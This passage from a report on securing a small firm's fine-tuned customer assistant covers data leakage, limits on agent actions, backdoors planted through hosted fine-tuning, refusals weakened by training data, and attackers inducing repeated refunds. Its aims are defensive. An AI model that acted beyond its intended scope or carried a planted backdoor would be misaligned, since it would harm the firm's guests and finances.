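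Three weeks later, the assistant gives a guest the key-safe code of a different guesthouse. The support manager switches the assistant off within minutes. The firm has no older version to return to, so the support desk answers the chats while the guesthouse changes its code. The developer searches the dataset, finds the code in 50 replies and deletes it from all of them. She checks the rest for similar codes, retrains the adapter and adds questions about door codes to her test. The controls didn't prevent the leak, but they helped the firm stop it quickly and trace it easily.

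### If the model can act

Sotiropoulos uses the term "excessive agency" for an AI system that can make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope. Testing alone can't rule this out, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limits. When Pennywort's assistant requests a refund for a guest, a separate program should check that the booking belongs to that guest and that the amount is within the limit. Only that program should hold the password to the booking system. The model should never receive card details.

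Pennywort needs a daily limit on the number of refunds as well as a limit on the size of each one. If the assistant can refund £20 at a time and an attacker gets it to do so 1,000 times, Pennywort loses £20,000. With a limit of ten refunds a day across all guests, it could lose at most £200 a day, or £600 if nobody noticed for three days. Staff can approve anything above the limit.

A firm whose model can use tools should also move the withdrawal plan to directly after the isolated machine in the list, because a faulty model can do more harm with every hour it runs. If the firm can't yet test the model or stop it quickly, it should release the assistant without the tools.

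### If the training material is dangerous

A laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens should first decide whether to train a model at all. It could instead keep the documents in a searchable store and have an untuned model read the relevant ones when a scientist asks a question. It could then limit which documents each person can access and delete documents later. Training spreads the information through the weights, and anyone who copies them may get all of it.

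Before a small firm trains a model on sensitive material, an outside expert should judge whether the model could help someone do something that the best public models can't. If the firm does train the model, it should not store the weights on a public hub, even in a private repository, and it should run the model on machines without an internet connection. Two people should have to approve any copy of the weights. A firm without the money or staff for these precautions shouldn't train on sensitive material.

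A firm can do less if its data is confidential but not dangerous to the public. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a law firm that combines an open model with its confidential casework. Such a firm mainly has to keep each client's information from other clients, and separate document permissions will usually do that better than a single tuned model.

### Are eight controls too many for 12 people?

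A week is a lot of time when one developer does nearly all the technical work, and she might need another day for each later release. The firm also can't easily pay somebody else to do it. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) estimated that 66 firms in the UK sold security for AI systems, and that only 14 specialised in it. The market has probably grown since, but a firm of 12 is still unlikely to be an attractive client.

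Pennywort doesn't have to do everything at once. The first three controls take about four hours together, and avoiding unknown adapters takes no time. A firm that stopped there would be safe from most known criminal campaigns on model hubs. The isolated machine and the comparison test take 28 of the 40 hours, but the firm can reuse most of that work.

The objection is stronger for a firm that wants to try a model for an afternoon. It could skip the comparison test and the withdrawal plan if the model never reaches customers, but it should still use a machine that holds no passwords or customer data. Once the model talks to guests and moves their money, a week of preparation adds little to the cost of running it. A firm that can't spare the week can offer a simpler chatbot that only answers questions.

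### Would a hosted fine-tuning service be safer?

A hosted service trains the model on its own machines, and the customer only uploads data. This would probably protect Pennywort better against malicious files, because the provider chooses the loading software and installs the updates. If the tuned weights never leave the provider, they also can't be lost if the developer loses her laptop. A hosted service is the better choice for a firm with nobody to maintain a server.

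Fine-tuning a hosted model leaves several of the risks in place. Souly and colleagues planted one of their backdoors through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Ordinary training data can also weaken a hosted model's refusals, and someone who steals the firm's access token may still be able to use the model. Pennywort would still have to protect its accounts, control its data, compare the models and plan for withdrawal.

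Hosted services can also pass on bad models from elsewhere, as Saraf and Balassiano showed on two of the largest. On Google's service, they reached a container with limited access, so the provider's isolation reduced the damage.

The firm also has to give the provider its customers' conversations. NCSC New Zealand recommends contracts that restrict the use of customer data for training, grant audit rights and set continuity requirements. A firm of 12 people can rarely negotiate these terms with a large provider, so it has to read the standard terms and choose a provider based on them. The provider may also retire the base model, which would leave the firm unable to use its known good version. Pennywort should keep its cleaned conversations and test questions on its own storage so that it can train a replacement elsewhere.
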